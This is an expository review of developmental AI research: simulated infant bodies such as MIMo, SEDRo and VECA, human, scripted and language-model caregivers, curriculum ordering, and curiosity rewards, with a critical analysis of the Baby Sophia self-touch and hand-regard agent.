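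To make the body grow, López, Lenz and colleagues fitted each measurement from a study of real children to a curve, *f*(*x*) = *a* log(*x* + *b*) + *c*, where *x* is age in months. They kept the density of each body part constant, so mass follows volume. Compared with World Health Organization (WHO) data, MIMo's height and head circumference stayed within one standard deviation of the average child's, and its weight rose similarly. The new version also sharpens MIMo's vision with age and can delay signals between its body and brain. With a 200-millisecond signal delay, MIMo took longer to learn to reach for a target, and its movements were shakier.

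MIMo is the most actively developed of the three. In 2026 some of its developers used it to study rolling over and recorded infant movements, and researchers in Prague added a simulated adult that holds it. *BabyBench* (López, Marcel and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 30 behaviours to learn and more than 20 scenes built around MIMo. A newer alternative, EMFANT, has bones modelled on medical scans and 162 muscle-tendon units, so it is better for studying muscles. The 2025 version of MIMo still had no hearing, so VECA suits experiments with sound.

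### Why the environment gives no reward

In most reinforcement learning, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward at every step. SEDRo sends only the observation, which includes the state of the infant's stomach. If the stomach reading rises from 0 to 3 after a feed, for example, the agent might give itself a reward of −1 for every step at 0 and +3 for the feed, or it might use another rule.

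This arrangement lets researchers put different learning programs into the same body without rewriting the world for each skill. It also prevents designers from building their goals for the agent into the world, though a programmer can still build them into the agent. A rule that rewards the agent whenever its hand touches its knee sets a task, even if the agent calculates the reward itself. To judge whether an agent discovered a behaviour on its own, researchers need to see the reward rule, whether it is in the world or in the agent.

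The BabyBench contest follows the same principle, but many experiments with these bodies do not. Mattern and colleagues gave MIMo outside rewards for reaching, standing up, touching its own body and catching a ball, and said they were not claiming that infants learn this way. Such experiments show that a learning program can control the body, but they are not examples of developmental learning.

### What sound and touch added in VECA

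Park and colleagues tested whether VECA's senses matter by removing them, a method called *ablation*. In one task, a buzzing ball came out of a wall and bounced around, and the agent had to get close enough to kick it. In the other, it had to lift a large block with both hands. They trained the agents with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. Agents with spatial sound learned the ball task faster and reached much higher scores than those without it. Touch gave a similar advantage in lifting the block.

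These results show that the simulated senses carry usable information. They are weak evidence on whether human-like senses help an agent develop in general, because Park and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which sound and touch were crucial, such as finding a buzzing ball. Both tasks also guided the agent with helper rewards, for heading towards the ball and for moving the hands closer to the block. A stronger test would train agents with and without each sense on a wide range of tasks, chosen before anyone knew which senses would help, and compare them on held-out tasks.

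### How a body can mislead

A learner uses whatever its simulated world allows, including things a baby could not do. In *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model*, Philipp, López and Triesch (2026) trained the simulated infant MIMo to roll from its back onto its front. They gave the same learning program less than three hours of simulated practice in bodies aged 1, 3, 6 and 9 months. Older bodies succeeded more often and rolled faster, as in real infants. But the six-month-old body rolled onto its side in about half a second, roughly six times faster than real babies. Some one-month-old bodies also learned to roll over, which real one-month-olds don't do.

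Philipp and colleagues give several reasons for the speed. MIMo's only goal was to roll, it had few of a real infant's limitations, and it received its signals without delay. They penalized it for effort, but they chose the highest penalty that still let more than 90% of the nine-month-old models succeed. Choosing the penalty this way did not ensure that the models would roll like babies.

They then combined bodies of one age with the strength of another. MIMo rarely succeeded at any size with the strength of a one-month-old, and size made little difference with the strength of a six- or nine-month-old. Strength therefore matters most for this milestone, and it is also one of the least certain parts of the model. Mattern and colleagues took many of the original values from the weakest of a group of children aged three to nine. López, Lenz and colleagues then scaled strength with the volume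 of each body part, because measurements of infants' strength are rare. In their tests, MIMo could lift its head and legs earlier than real babies, although it did not have to learn how. The WHO comparison supports MIMo's size at a given age, but not its strength. Anyone who claims that an agent reaches a milestone at the right age should repeat the experiment with a weaker and a stronger body.

A body can also be the wrong age for the behavior being modeled. The standard MIMo in the BabyBench contest had the dimensions of an 18-month-old, but babies touch their own bodies before birth and start to watch their hands at two or three months.

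Simplified touch can also miss contact with parts of the body. Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026), in *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, covered an actor's upper body in paint and had her hold a newborn-sized doll, so the paint marked where they touched. They then compared the marks with the readings of MIMo's touch sensors in the same poses. The simulation detected most of the touched areas but missed contact with the head, largely because it models the head as a sphere. An agent that learned about its body from these signals would learn too little about its head.

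Results from one body may not apply to another. López, Kanazawa and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids*, replayed a six-month-old's movements on iCub, EMFANT and MIMo. The sensory patterns of any two bodies had a correlation of only about 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. MIMo copied the baby's posture best, with an average error of 4.6 mm, but a simulated iCub came closest to the baby's pattern of self-touch. They left the real iCub out of the self-touch comparison to protect its brittle hands.

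Skills learned in simulation can transfer to a real robot when the simulator models that particular robot. ToddlerBot's simulation is based on careful measurements of its motors, and skills learned there worked on the real robot without further training. MIMo models a human infant, so it has no matching robot. A team that wants a working robot should start with a simulator of that robot, even though the simulated version will have the same poor senses as the real one.

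## Providing a caregiver

An agent with a body and a world still needs someone to respond to it. Unlike a recording, a caregiver responds to what the learner has just done. Suppose a baby picks up a cup and babbles. Her father can answer within a second, notice that she is looking at the cup and name it. He can then hold out a spoon for her to drop into the cup, which she can almost manage alone.

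Psychologists call a response *contingent* when it depends on the child's behaviour, and timing is a large part of this. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* reviews an experiment in which mothers answered their nine-month-olds' babbling with either a clear vowel or a word that alternated consonants and vowels. These babies changed their babbling to match. Other babies, who heard recordings of their mothers' answers out of step with their babbling, did not pick up the patterns.

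The spoon illustrates what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the "zone of proximal development", the range of problems that a learner can solve with help but not alone. In *Less is More* (2025), a simulated caregiver used this principle to teach an artificial learner to point at objects. The caregiver accepted vague pointing at first and became stricter after each success. The learner mastered the task faster than one whose caregiver was strict from the start.

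### Live and recorded tutoring

*Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) is the best-known evidence that babies need a live person. Young babies can distinguish the speech sounds of any language, but between 6 and 12 months they lose much of this ability for languages they do not hear. Kuhl and colleagues tested whether brief exposure to Mandarin would reverse the decline in American babies, and whether it mattered how the babies heard it.

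In the first experiment, 32 nine-month-olds were randomly assigned to sessions in Mandarin or English. Each baby had twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks, about five hours in total. Four native speakers took turns reading children's books and playing with toys, using each baby's name and making frequent eye contact.

The test used two Mandarin consonants that English lacks. Each baby heard one of them repeatedly and learned to turn its head when the sound changed, because a mechanical toy then started to move. The score was the average of the percentage of changes when the baby turned and the percentage of non-changes when it stayed still, so random turning would give 50%. The ten babies who completed the Mandarin sessions averaged 65.7%, compared with 56.7% for the eleven who completed the English ones. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies of a similar age in Taiwan.

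In the second experiment, another 32 babies received the Mandarin lessons on DVD, half with picture and sound and half with sound only. The same four speakers used the same materials, and the babies heard about 50,000 syllables on average, compared with 33,000 in the live sessions. Neither group did better than the babies who had heard only English.

This is good evidence that live tutoring worked and the recordings did not, but it doesn't show which feature of a live person made the difference. Babies paid less attention to the recordings. On a five-point scale, observers rated their attention at 3.53 with the live Mandarin speakers, 2.79 with the video and 1.48 with sound alone. The groups were also small, and because the recorded lessons were a separate experiment, babies were not randomly assigned to live or recorded tutors. Eleven babies did not finish the first experiment, compared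 with four in the second.

Later researchers tried to separate responsiveness from physical presence. In a study that *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* reviews, toddlers learned invented verbs such as "meeping" from an experimenter who was in the room, on a video call, or in a recording of her video call with another child, where she could not respond to them. According to *Effects of screen exposure on young children's cognitive development*, contingent communication with a person on a screen can overcome toddlers' usual difficulty in learning from video. However, in *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) tested 176 children aged 24 and 30 months with responsive and unresponsive speakers, both live and on screen, and found that responsiveness on a screen was not enough to support word learning. Real responsiveness seems to matter less to preschoolers, since *Preschoolers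 Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* reports no advantage for a real partner over a video that only appears to respond.

Whether an artificial agent could learn from recordings may depend on why they failed with babies. If the babies lost interest, a program that processes every frame might learn well from a DVD. Kuhl and colleagues also suggest that a live speaker provides information, because babies follow her gaze to the object she is naming, which may help them pick out the word. In that case, a program that could not see where the speaker was looking would miss the same information.

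### What parents and toddlers look at

Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, measures these exchanges directly. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes how his team fits both parent and child with a headband that has two cameras pointing at the wearer's eyes and one pointing outwards. Families can spend time in a laboratory that resembles an apartment, with nearly 30 more cameras in its walls and ceiling. Yu first tried the trackers on his own children and found that when he pointed at something and told them to look, they often could not see it.

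In *The infant's view redefines the problem of referential uncertainty*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave 36 toddlers, about 19 months old on average, 24 toys to play with. They asked the parents to play as they liked and did not mention language. In 224 minutes of play, the parents named toys 1,508 times. The researchers checked where each child looked in the three seconds after a parent began to name a toy.

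In 65% of cases, the child looked at the named toy either for the whole three seconds or not at all, and the two were about equally common. Children who never looked at the named toy usually concentrated on one other toy. A toddler who hears a new word therefore tends to be looking at a single object, often the wrong one. Earlier research found that children are more likely to learn a name if they look at the object longer after hearing it, so a caregiver can help by naming whatever the child is already looking at.

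Studies of shared reading support the same conclusion. Oppenheimer reports that children's own pointing focused attention better than their parents' pointing, and that toddlers learned words more efficiently when they took the lead. Zhang, Sander and colleagues (2025) found in *The roles of speech complexity and pointing gesture in guiding children's attention* that simple sentences held the attention of 18- to 24-month-olds best when the sentences accompanied the children's own gestures.

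Parents and babies can find a shared object by watching each other's hands, without depending mainly on each other's eyes. Yu and Smith (2013), in *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, tracked one-year-olds and their parents during play and found that they could coordinate this way, since hands show more precisely than gaze which object the other person means. *Who Leads and Who Follows?* reports that even at 15 months, when babies followed a parent's look, they had looked at the parent's face first less than half the time. A simulated caregiver therefore needs hands that hold and move things more urgently than it needs realistic eyes.

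A simulated caregiver also needs to know what the agent is looking at. This is easier for a program than for a parent because the simulator can report it exactly, so the caregiver could name the right object every time. That might make learning more efficient, but the agent's lessons would be much clearer than a toddler's. A team that wants to model real word learning should make its caregiver name things the agent isn't looking at about as often as parents do.

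### People as caregivers

A person beside a robot, such as the robot-sitter who raised SAIL, can respond to anything the robot does and needs no programming. This takes money and attention, but the main drawback is that it is hard to give two robots the same upbringing, which Pothula and colleagues called an open problem. More evidence may come from a 30-million-dollar centre that the US National Science Foundation is funding. Oppenheimer writes that Yu will lead the centre's network of homes, cafés and care residences, where researchers will record how people and robots adapt to each other.

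A person can instead enter the agent's simulated world through a virtual-reality headset. Other researchers had already used this method to collect data on people interacting with robots, and Pothula and colleagues suggested using it to give their simulated infant real conversation. The method can record every movement, but the person still acts in real time and can look after only one agent, so the team can no longer run many copies at once.

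### A scripted mother

The mother character in SEDRo needs no human operator. Pothula and colleagues create each social scene in four steps:

1. They choose an important kind of interaction from the research on child development.
2. They write a scenario for it.
3. Actors perform the scenario while a motion-capture system records their movements.
4. The team adds the recording to SEDRo with a schedule for when it should happen.

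In *Modeling Social Interaction for Baby in Simulated Environment for Developmental Robotics* (Mondol, Pothula and Park, 2020), the mother feeds the baby agent at set times of day and when it cries because its stomach level has fallen below a threshold. She holds up a toy, looks at it and describes it in simple words. When an older baby grabs or touches something, she describes that too. In the first version, the agent received her speech as text, one letter at a time, without the rhythm and exaggerated pitch people use when talking to babies.

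The mother speaks only scheduled lines and set responses to actions such as cooing or touching a toy. Pothula and colleagues therefore stopped at twelve months, when children know a few words. They argue that conversation in the first year is mostly one-way, and acknowledge that their scenes could not support language learning beyond that age. But the babbling experiment suggests that nine-month-olds already learn from when and how their mothers answer. A fixed reply to each coo would get the timing right, but someone would have to write every variation in what the mother says. Mondol and colleagues planned a library with several responses to the same action. This would help, but each scene takes considerable work to produce.

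### Language models as caregivers

A language model can act as a caregiver that responds to whatever the learner says without scripted replies. Most of the evidence so far comes from small language models that learn from larger ones. The small models have no bodies, so these experiments test a caregiver's conversation and feedback but not its ability to notice what a learner is holding.

The BabyLM contest added an interaction track in 2025. A student model could receive at most 100 million different words from outside, including the teacher's, and write at most 100 million of its own (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

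The winners were Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), with *Once Upon a Time*. They trained a student on ordinary text, then repeatedly gave it the opening of a fairy tale to continue. The teacher, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward was

*R* = [(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃)/9 + 0.4 × *L*/100] / 1.4,

plus a term that kept the student close to its original behaviour. Here *s*₁ to *s*₃ are the teacher's scores and *L* is the story's length in tokens, up to 100. A 50-token story with scores of 2, 2 and 1 earns 0.54. A 100-token story with the same scores earns 0.68, so the extra length is worth nearly two points from the teacher. The student that started with the least training, 20 million words, learned to write long stories that still scored almost zero.

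Better-prepared students improved a great deal. A student with 90 million words of ordinary training and 1 million words of interaction scored higher than one with 500 million words of ordinary training alone. Mayer Martins and colleagues concluded that the interaction was equivalent to 410 million words of ordinary training. However, the teacher that scored the students had also rewarded them during the interaction, and the 1 million words exclude the 331,200 stories the student wrote. On the contest's own tests, the student with the most training got better at keeping track of objects in a text, from 30.3% to 33.1%, but most of its other results barely changed.

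In the contest as a whole, the winner scored 37.6, compared with 37.3 for the organisers' own interactive model and 43.5 for the best model trained only on ordinary text. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that interaction was not yet as effective as plain training, but part of the gap comes from differences in model design. The winner used the older GPT-2 design, which scored 36.2 with ordinary text alone.

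In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a large model to teach small models conversation. When asked what it liked to do in summer, one small model repeated the question and began to talk about winter. They had the large model rewrite such replies, then trained the small model, the student, to prefer the rewritten versions. Its replies became more grammatical and coherent. They also tried a teacher that adjusted its language to the student's level, as parents do, but this added little. Students trained on fewer than 100 million words often repeated themselves or became incoherent, so this kind of teacher may be of little use to a beginner.

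Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) studied feedback from real parents in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*. They used CHILDES, a large archive of conversations with children, to train programs that predict how a parent would respond to a sentence. Each program then rewarded a small language model for sentences likely to get one kind of response. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance that a sentence was grammatical, for models first trained on 1 million or 10 million words of speech to children.

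| Response that earned a reward | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Not asking for clarification ("what?") | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledging the child ("okay") | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Showing positive emotion | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Staying on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The last result is surprising, because attentive parents stay on the child's topic. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reward may have encouraged errors, since parents often repeat a child's faulty sentence correctly. Their students also received only a number as feedback, whereas a child who says "I eat" and hears "Mommy eats too" gets a reply with a correct verb in it. Turing likewise wanted the teacher to have a richer channel than reward and punishment.

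None of the rewards based on parents reliably improved the models' ability to tell a grammatical sentence from a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A reward aimed directly at grammatical errors did, so the method could in principle teach grammar. The parental rewards may have made the models' own sentences safer without teaching them new rules, but Liu and colleagues think it is too early to say because the tests cover different errors from those children usually make.

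### Responsive caregivers and repeatable experiments

A caregiver that responds to the agent will treat two agents differently as soon as they behave differently, so if one does better, it is hard to know whether it learned better or had a better upbringing. A recorded caregiver removes this problem but can't respond to the agent. Infant researchers face the same tradeoff, and *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning* points out that most of their screen-based studies show babies a face whose behaviour was fixed in advance.

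One way around this is to keep the caregiver's rules the same and let its actions vary. Two agents in the same version of SEDRo meet a mother who follows the same script, even if one cries more and so sees her more often. Pothula and colleagues planned to number each version of the nursery, since adding scenes changes the upbringing. When the caregiver is a language model, a team has to keep the model, its instructions and its random settings the same. Mayer Martins and colleagues kept their teacher fixed throughout training. A model is easier to keep fixed if researchers can download it, because a company can change or withdraw a model it runs, such as the Gemini and Claude models that Salhan and colleagues used in preliminary tests.

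People cannot follow rules so exactly, but researchers can limit how much their behavior varies. Kuhl and colleagues prescribed the books and toys, rotated the four speakers and counted the syllables each group heard.

Complete logs of what the agent and caregiver did let other researchers check what happened, and Mayer Martins and colleagues published every story their students wrote. Replaying a log to a new agent does not repeat the experiment exactly, because the recorded caregiver was responding to a different agent. That mismatch is a useful comparison, as in the software version of the kitten carousel. If an agent learns as much from another agent's log as from its own caregiver, the caregiver's responses to it were not important.

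### How a caregiver can spoil the results

A caregiver may do the task for the agent. SEDRo's mother feeds the baby on schedule even if it never cries, so a full stomach does not show that the agent has learned to ask for food. Similarly, an agent that sits up while a simulated adult supports its back has not learned to sit. Researchers should score only what the agent does itself, and can confirm the result by removing the caregiver.

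The caregiver may also reveal the answers to the test. A language model acting as the caregiver may have been trained on published descriptions of infant experiments, including the correct responses, and could pass them on in conversation. The BabyLM organisers kept some of their tests secret until two weeks before the deadline. They also barred student models from seeing a teacher's internal workings or the probabilities it gave to different words, which would have let them copy it more directly. To avoid accidentally guiding the baby during Kuhl's tests, the parent and the assistant listened to music on headphones so that they could not hear the sounds.

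Finally, the caregiver may differ between the agents a team compares. In the toy study by Yu and colleagues, one parent named toys 110 times and another only four times, although both had the same instructions. If two learning programs had those parents, the second program would look much worse at learning words. A team can assign caregivers at random, report how much each agent heard, and repeat the experiment several times. Liu and colleagues ran 27 combinations of random starting points for each reward and amount of training. In the BabyLM contest, entrants could choose from a list of teachers and retrain them as they wished, so the rankings compare pairs of teacher and student. A better score does not necessarily mean that the student had a better way of learning.

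## Ordering the agent's experience and rewarding its curiosity

Even an attentive caregiver leaves a baby alone for much of the day to kick, stare and grab whatever is near. The designer of an artificial agent has two main ways to influence what it learns from when it is left alone like this. One is to control the order of its experience, for example by giving it blurred eyesight and weak muscles that improve with age, or by starting every practice session in the same easy pose before varying it. The other is to give it an intrinsic reward, so that it seeks out experiences it can learn from. Designers often use both, which makes it hard to tell which one produced a result.

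### Why start with less

The argument for starting small is clearest for movement. The simpler version of the simulated infant MIMo has 44 joint axes. If each axis could only turn one way, turn the other or stay still, the agent would have 3⁴⁴, or about 10²¹, possible commands at each moment. With eight axes it would have 6,561. Weak muscles and resting limbs reduce what the agent has to explore, and each new ability then adds a little to what it already controls.

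A blurred picture shows outlines but little texture, so a learner that starts with blurred pictures has to rely on outlines. In a piece from the International Congress of Infant Studies, researchers suggest that babies' poor eyesight may help them learn to recognise things in this way.

A maturing body also indirectly affects the order of a baby's experiences. A baby who cannot crawl sees only what is nearby or what other people bring. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that reaching, walking and using tools change the data available for later learning. Researchers can study this effect with the growing version of MIMo in *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development*.

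*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews two findings that support changing an agent's training over time. Arditi and colleagues gradually expanded what an agent could observe during training, and it learned faster and finished with better performance. Nussenbaum and Hartley fitted reinforcement-learning models to people's choices and found that the best-fitting settings differed systematically between age groups. A designer might therefore vary the agent's learning rule, as well as its body, with age.

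But starting with less takes up training time, and habits formed under an early restriction may be hard to lose.

### Rewarding surprise or rewarding progress

The simplest curiosity reward is the agent's own prediction error. Before each action, the agent predicts what it will sense next, *ŝ*. It then compares the prediction with what it actually senses, *s*, and receives the squared difference as its reward:

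*r* = *e* = ‖*ŝ* − *s*‖².

This sends the agent towards things it does not yet understand, but also towards things nobody could predict, such as the static on an untuned television.

Suppose an agent can shake a rattle or watch static. Its error on the rattle halves with each try, while its error on the static stays at 0.5. In the table, *progress* is the drop in error since the previous try.

| Try | Rattle: error | Rattle: progress | Static: error | Static: progress |
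|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | – |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for error prefers the rattle at first, but from the second try on, the static gives a higher reward. A hundred tries at the static give a total reward of 50, while the rattle's total could never exceed 1.6. An agent rewarded for progress has no reason to watch the static.

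The reward for learning progress is

*r*(*t*) = *ē*(*t* − *τ*) − *ē*(*t*),

where *ē* is the average error over recent tries at one kind of activity and *τ* is how far back the agent looks for comparison. Averaging matters because real errors fluctuate. If the error on the static happened to be 0.53 on one try and 0.47 on the next, an agent that compared single tries would count 0.06 of progress where there was none.

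The agent must also compare its prediction errors only across similar situations. If it watched static and then turned to a blank wall, its error would fall from 0.5 to 0 although it had learned nothing. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner addressed this in a 2007 experiment with AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Their program divided the robot's experience into regions of similar situations, gave each region its own predictor, and split a region when it had collected too many examples. The robot usually chose the action with the greatest expected progress and sometimes chose at random.

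In one experiment, researchers put a robot on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite, a hanging toy it could swat, and a second robot that answered its calls. At first its movements were disorganised. Later it concentrated on one kind of action at a time, often aimed at the wrong object, such as trying to bite something it could not bite. It then learned which action suited which toy, and eventually spent more of its time calling to the other robot.

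The reward rule did not mention toys, biting or calling, so the order of the stages came from what was easy or hard to predict. But the designers chose the robot's few actions and gave it simple sensors, such as one for whether it had something in its mouth. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding learning progress can produce a sequence of stages in a small, carefully prepared world, but not that the method works with thousands of raw sensor readings, where dividing experience into sensible regions is much harder.

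More recent work combines curiosity with a fixed order. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), from October, a robot chooses actions that will provide useful data for its visual model. The robot first moves without touching anything, to learn how its actions change the camera's view, and only later acts on objects. As the model improves, the most informative actions change, so the robot has to adapt its choices.

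### Baby Sophia learns to touch itself

The BabyBench contest, described earlier, left entrants to write their own rewards for self-touch and *hand regard* (watching one's own hands). Entries were due on 1 September 2025, and the organisers would announce the winner at ICDL in Prague on 19 September and award a prize of 150 euros, according to *BabyBench 2025 Competition* (López, Marcel and colleagues, 2025). Entries were also judged on whether the learning method was plausible for an infant, and the contest encouraged entrants to reproduce how often and where babies touch themselves at different ages.

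*Baby Sophia* (Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that attempted both behaviours in MIMo's body. The team, mostly from the Athena Research Center in Greece, trained it with PPO, the reinforcement-learning method Park and colleagues used for their virtual toddler.

MIMo's skin sends 17,175 touch readings at every step, and these fluctuate with every minor contact. Zarifis and colleagues divided the sensors into 68 regions, such as parts of the face, torso, arms, legs and feet, and gave the agent the average reading in each. A region counted as touched if its average was above 0.1. In a typical region of about 250 sensors, a touch counts if 50 sensors read 0.6 and the rest read zero, since the average is 0.12. If only ten sensors read 1.0, the average is 0.04 and the touch does not count. The agent may therefore get no credit for a light touch with one fingertip.

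This makes learning much easier, but it also means that Baby Sophia's designers gave it a map of its own body, which babies may have to acquire. Psychologists are interested in self-touch partly because it may help babies build that map.

The reward had four parts. An *episode* here means one practice session, after which the simulator resets the body.

| Part of the reward | When the agent receives it | Amount |
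|---|---|---|
| Touch novelty | First touch of a region ever | 5 |
| | First touch of a region in an episode | 1 |
| | Repeated touches | +0.5 falling to −0.5 |
| Contact novelty | First contact between one hand and a region ever | 10 |
| | First such contact in an episode | 2 |
| Milestones | Touching 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 different parts in one episode | 5 each |
| Balance | End of an episode, if the numbers of parts touched by each hand differ by no more than 3 | 10 |

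The reward for repeated touches is

0.5 × [2 / (1 + e^(0.5(*c* − 10))) − 1],

where *c* is the number of touches of that region in the episode. The second touch earns about 0.48, the tenth earns nothing, and the fourteenth costs 0.38. Zarifis and colleagues call this an "anti-boredom" mechanism, because it allows the agent to explore one place for a while and then pushes it to move on.

The first time the left hand ever touches the right knee, the agent receives a reward of 5 + 10 = 15. In a later episode, the same touch earns 1 + 2 = 3. An episode in which the agent touches 32 parts, 28 with the left hand and 30 with the right, earns 32 for touch novelty, 116 for contact novelty, 30 for milestones and 10 for balance, or 188 before counting repeated touches. Almost all of that total comes from covering the body.

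These parts all reward novelty instead of measuring prediction error or learning progress. Novelty takes less computation because the program only has to remember what has already happened. Rewarding it works well here because the body has a limited number of parts to discover. But in a room with a television, each new frame of static could also count as novel.

### What the two-stage curriculum added

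Zarifis and colleagues trained the agent for 8 million steps. In the first 4 million, every episode began in the same pose. After that, MIMo's joints began each episode at random angles. For comparison, they trained two other agents for 8 million steps each, one always starting from the fixed pose and the other always from random poses. They then tested each agent in 100 episodes with random starting poses.

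| Training | Score in training | Score in the test | Parts touched, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pose only | 0.85 | 0.72 | 26 |
| Random poses only | 0.75 | 0.68 | 24 |
| Fixed, then random | 0.88 | 0.85 | 32 |

The agent that trained only from the fixed pose did well in training but dropped by 0.13 in the test, which suggests that it had partly learned movements that worked only from that pose. The agent that trained only from random poses did worst, although its training matched the test exactly. It apparently never learned the basic movements well. The two-stage agent had half as much practice with random poses but made better use of it.

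This is useful evidence for putting easy conditions first, but Zarifis and colleagues give one result for each kind of training and no spread across repeated runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary quite a bit between random starting points, so part of the difference could be luck. The researchers also did not try the reverse order, random poses and then the fixed one, so the benefit could come from mixing the two conditions instead of from their order.

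The agent senses 68 regions, 34 on each side of the body, but its score is out of 34, so the scoring seems to count the left and right versions of a part as one. If so, touching 32 of 34 parts does not mean that the agent reached 94% of its body.

### One hand in view

For hand regard, the agent first had to find out what its hands looked like. It made random movements for 10,000 steps while the program looked for blobs in the images from its two eyes and followed each one from frame to frame. If a blob's path correlated above 0.6 with the sensed movements of the body, the program classified it as a hand and recorded its colour and size. Nobody labelled the images or specified a skin colour. This is learning by acting, because the agent can identify its hand only by moving its arm and seeing what moves with it.

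The next step was to reward the agent for keeping its hands in view. Because the agent has two eyes and two hands, the program can detect a hand up to four times at each time step.

| Hands detected, across both eyes | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 |

The agent also received a penalty of 0.05 at every step and a small reward or penalty depending on how fast its hands moved. It trained for 175,000 steps with only one arm, 175,000 with only the other, and then 1.5 million with both.

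Zarifis and colleagues report an average hand-regard score of 50.6%. This is how often each eye saw each hand in the test:

| | Left hand | Right hand |
|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Right eye | 98.5% | 4.4% |

The average, (99.6 + 98.5 + 0.0 + 4.4) / 4 = 50.6, is misleading about what the agent learned, because an agent that watched both hands half the time would get about the same score. This agent held its left hand in front of its face, waving gently, with its right arm out of sight.

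The agent stopped there because it had no easy way to discover that seeing both hands would earn much more. Seeing the left hand with both eyes earned 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 per step, or 450 over a 1,000-step test, while seeing both hands with both eyes would have earned 1.95 per step, or 1,950. Small movements of a right arm that is out of sight do not change the number of hands detected, so they earn nothing extra. Turning the head to look for the right hand risks losing sight of the left, and an agent that sees no hand loses 0.15 per step.

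Searching for both hands would have earned the agent more points overall. If it spent ten steps with no hand in view, it would lose 6 points, then recover them in four steps once it could see both hands. But a learning program can take advantage of this only after it has happened to find both hands and keep them in view. PPO explores by adding random variation to each movement, and Zarifis and colleagues conclude that this variation was too small to get the agent out of its one-handed habit. Practising with each arm separately did not prevent this habit.

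The proposed changes are a reward for balance between the hands and more exploration. Rewarding learning progress might also have helped, because an agent that had fully learned to watch its left hand would no longer get any reward for doing so. It would eventually stop watching its hands altogether, as babies do.

### Was the progression programmed?

Zarifis and colleagues write that Baby Sophia's skills progressed naturally, like an infant's, and that this progression "was not explicitly programmed". They also conclude that curiosity alone can drive this kind of learning.

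The claim is true in the narrow sense that nobody told the agent which muscles to move or in what order to touch its body. But the reward specified much of the outcome. The agent touched many parts of its body because it received bonuses for reaching 5, 10, 15 and more of them, and it moved on from each part because it eventually lost points for staying there. It used both hands about equally in self-touch, where it could lose 10 points for an unequal split, and it used one hand in hand regard, where there was no balance bonus. The comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that the balance came from the reward and not from curiosity. Zarifis and colleagues themselves say that infants' progress inspired the milestone rewards.

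The word "curiosity" fits hand regard even less well. Only the reward for hand movement resembles surprise, and under the published formula it never exceeds 0.004 per step, compared with 0.5 for seeing one hand with both eyes. The designers essentially rewarded the agent for keeping its hands in view, so hand regard was a task they set.

The order in which an agent first touches its body parts would count as unprogrammed if the reward didn't specify it. Real babies touch their faces and heads first, then their torsos, and later their hips, legs and feet. They begin to reach across the middle of their bodies at around three to four months. Baby Sophia's reward is the same for touching a cheek as for touching a toe, so a head-to-foot order would be an interesting result. Zarifis and colleagues do not report when the agent first touched each part.

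A team could settle the question by recording those times in repeated runs with and without the milestone and balance bonuses. It should also run an agent that moves at random, because even random movements reach some parts of the body sooner than others. If all three agents touched the face before the feet, the order would come from the length of MIMo's arms.

### Training machine vision in age order

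Experiments that use recorded or altered images can test how the order of experience affects learning, without the complication of a reward. For *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues used video from cameras that babies wore on their heads at home, with about 40 hours from each of three age groups (2 to 4, 6 to 8 and 10 to 12 months). They trained a network in three stages of 5,000 steps each to fill in hidden parts of short clips, a task that requires no labels.

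Sheybani and colleagues trained one network on babies' videos in order of age, from youngest to oldest. A second saw the same videos in reverse order, a third saw a mixture of ages at every stage, and a fourth trained on recordings by adults. The researchers then tested how well a simple classifier could recognise actions in videos and how toys moved, using what each network had learned. The network trained in age order did best on all the tests, and the one trained in reverse order did worst.

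Sheybani and colleagues suspected that the youngest babies' videos helped because so little happens in them. A two-month-old cannot move much and often looks at simple scenes for a long time. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* describes this slow, stable input as a possible scaffold for learning what stays the same when a view changes. To test their explanation, Sheybani's team repeated the experiment with single frames instead of clips, and with frames from each age that had about the same number of edges. Both changes made the advantage of age order much smaller. A designer may therefore be able to get this benefit by starting with slow, simple scenes, without using babies' videos.

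The effect was also smaller with two other learning methods, and it shrank as training went on. Order seems to have helped the network learn sooner, which is useful when data or computing power is limited. With enough training, a network that saw everything in random order might catch up. Sheybani and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how much curricula help in ordinary training with labelled data.

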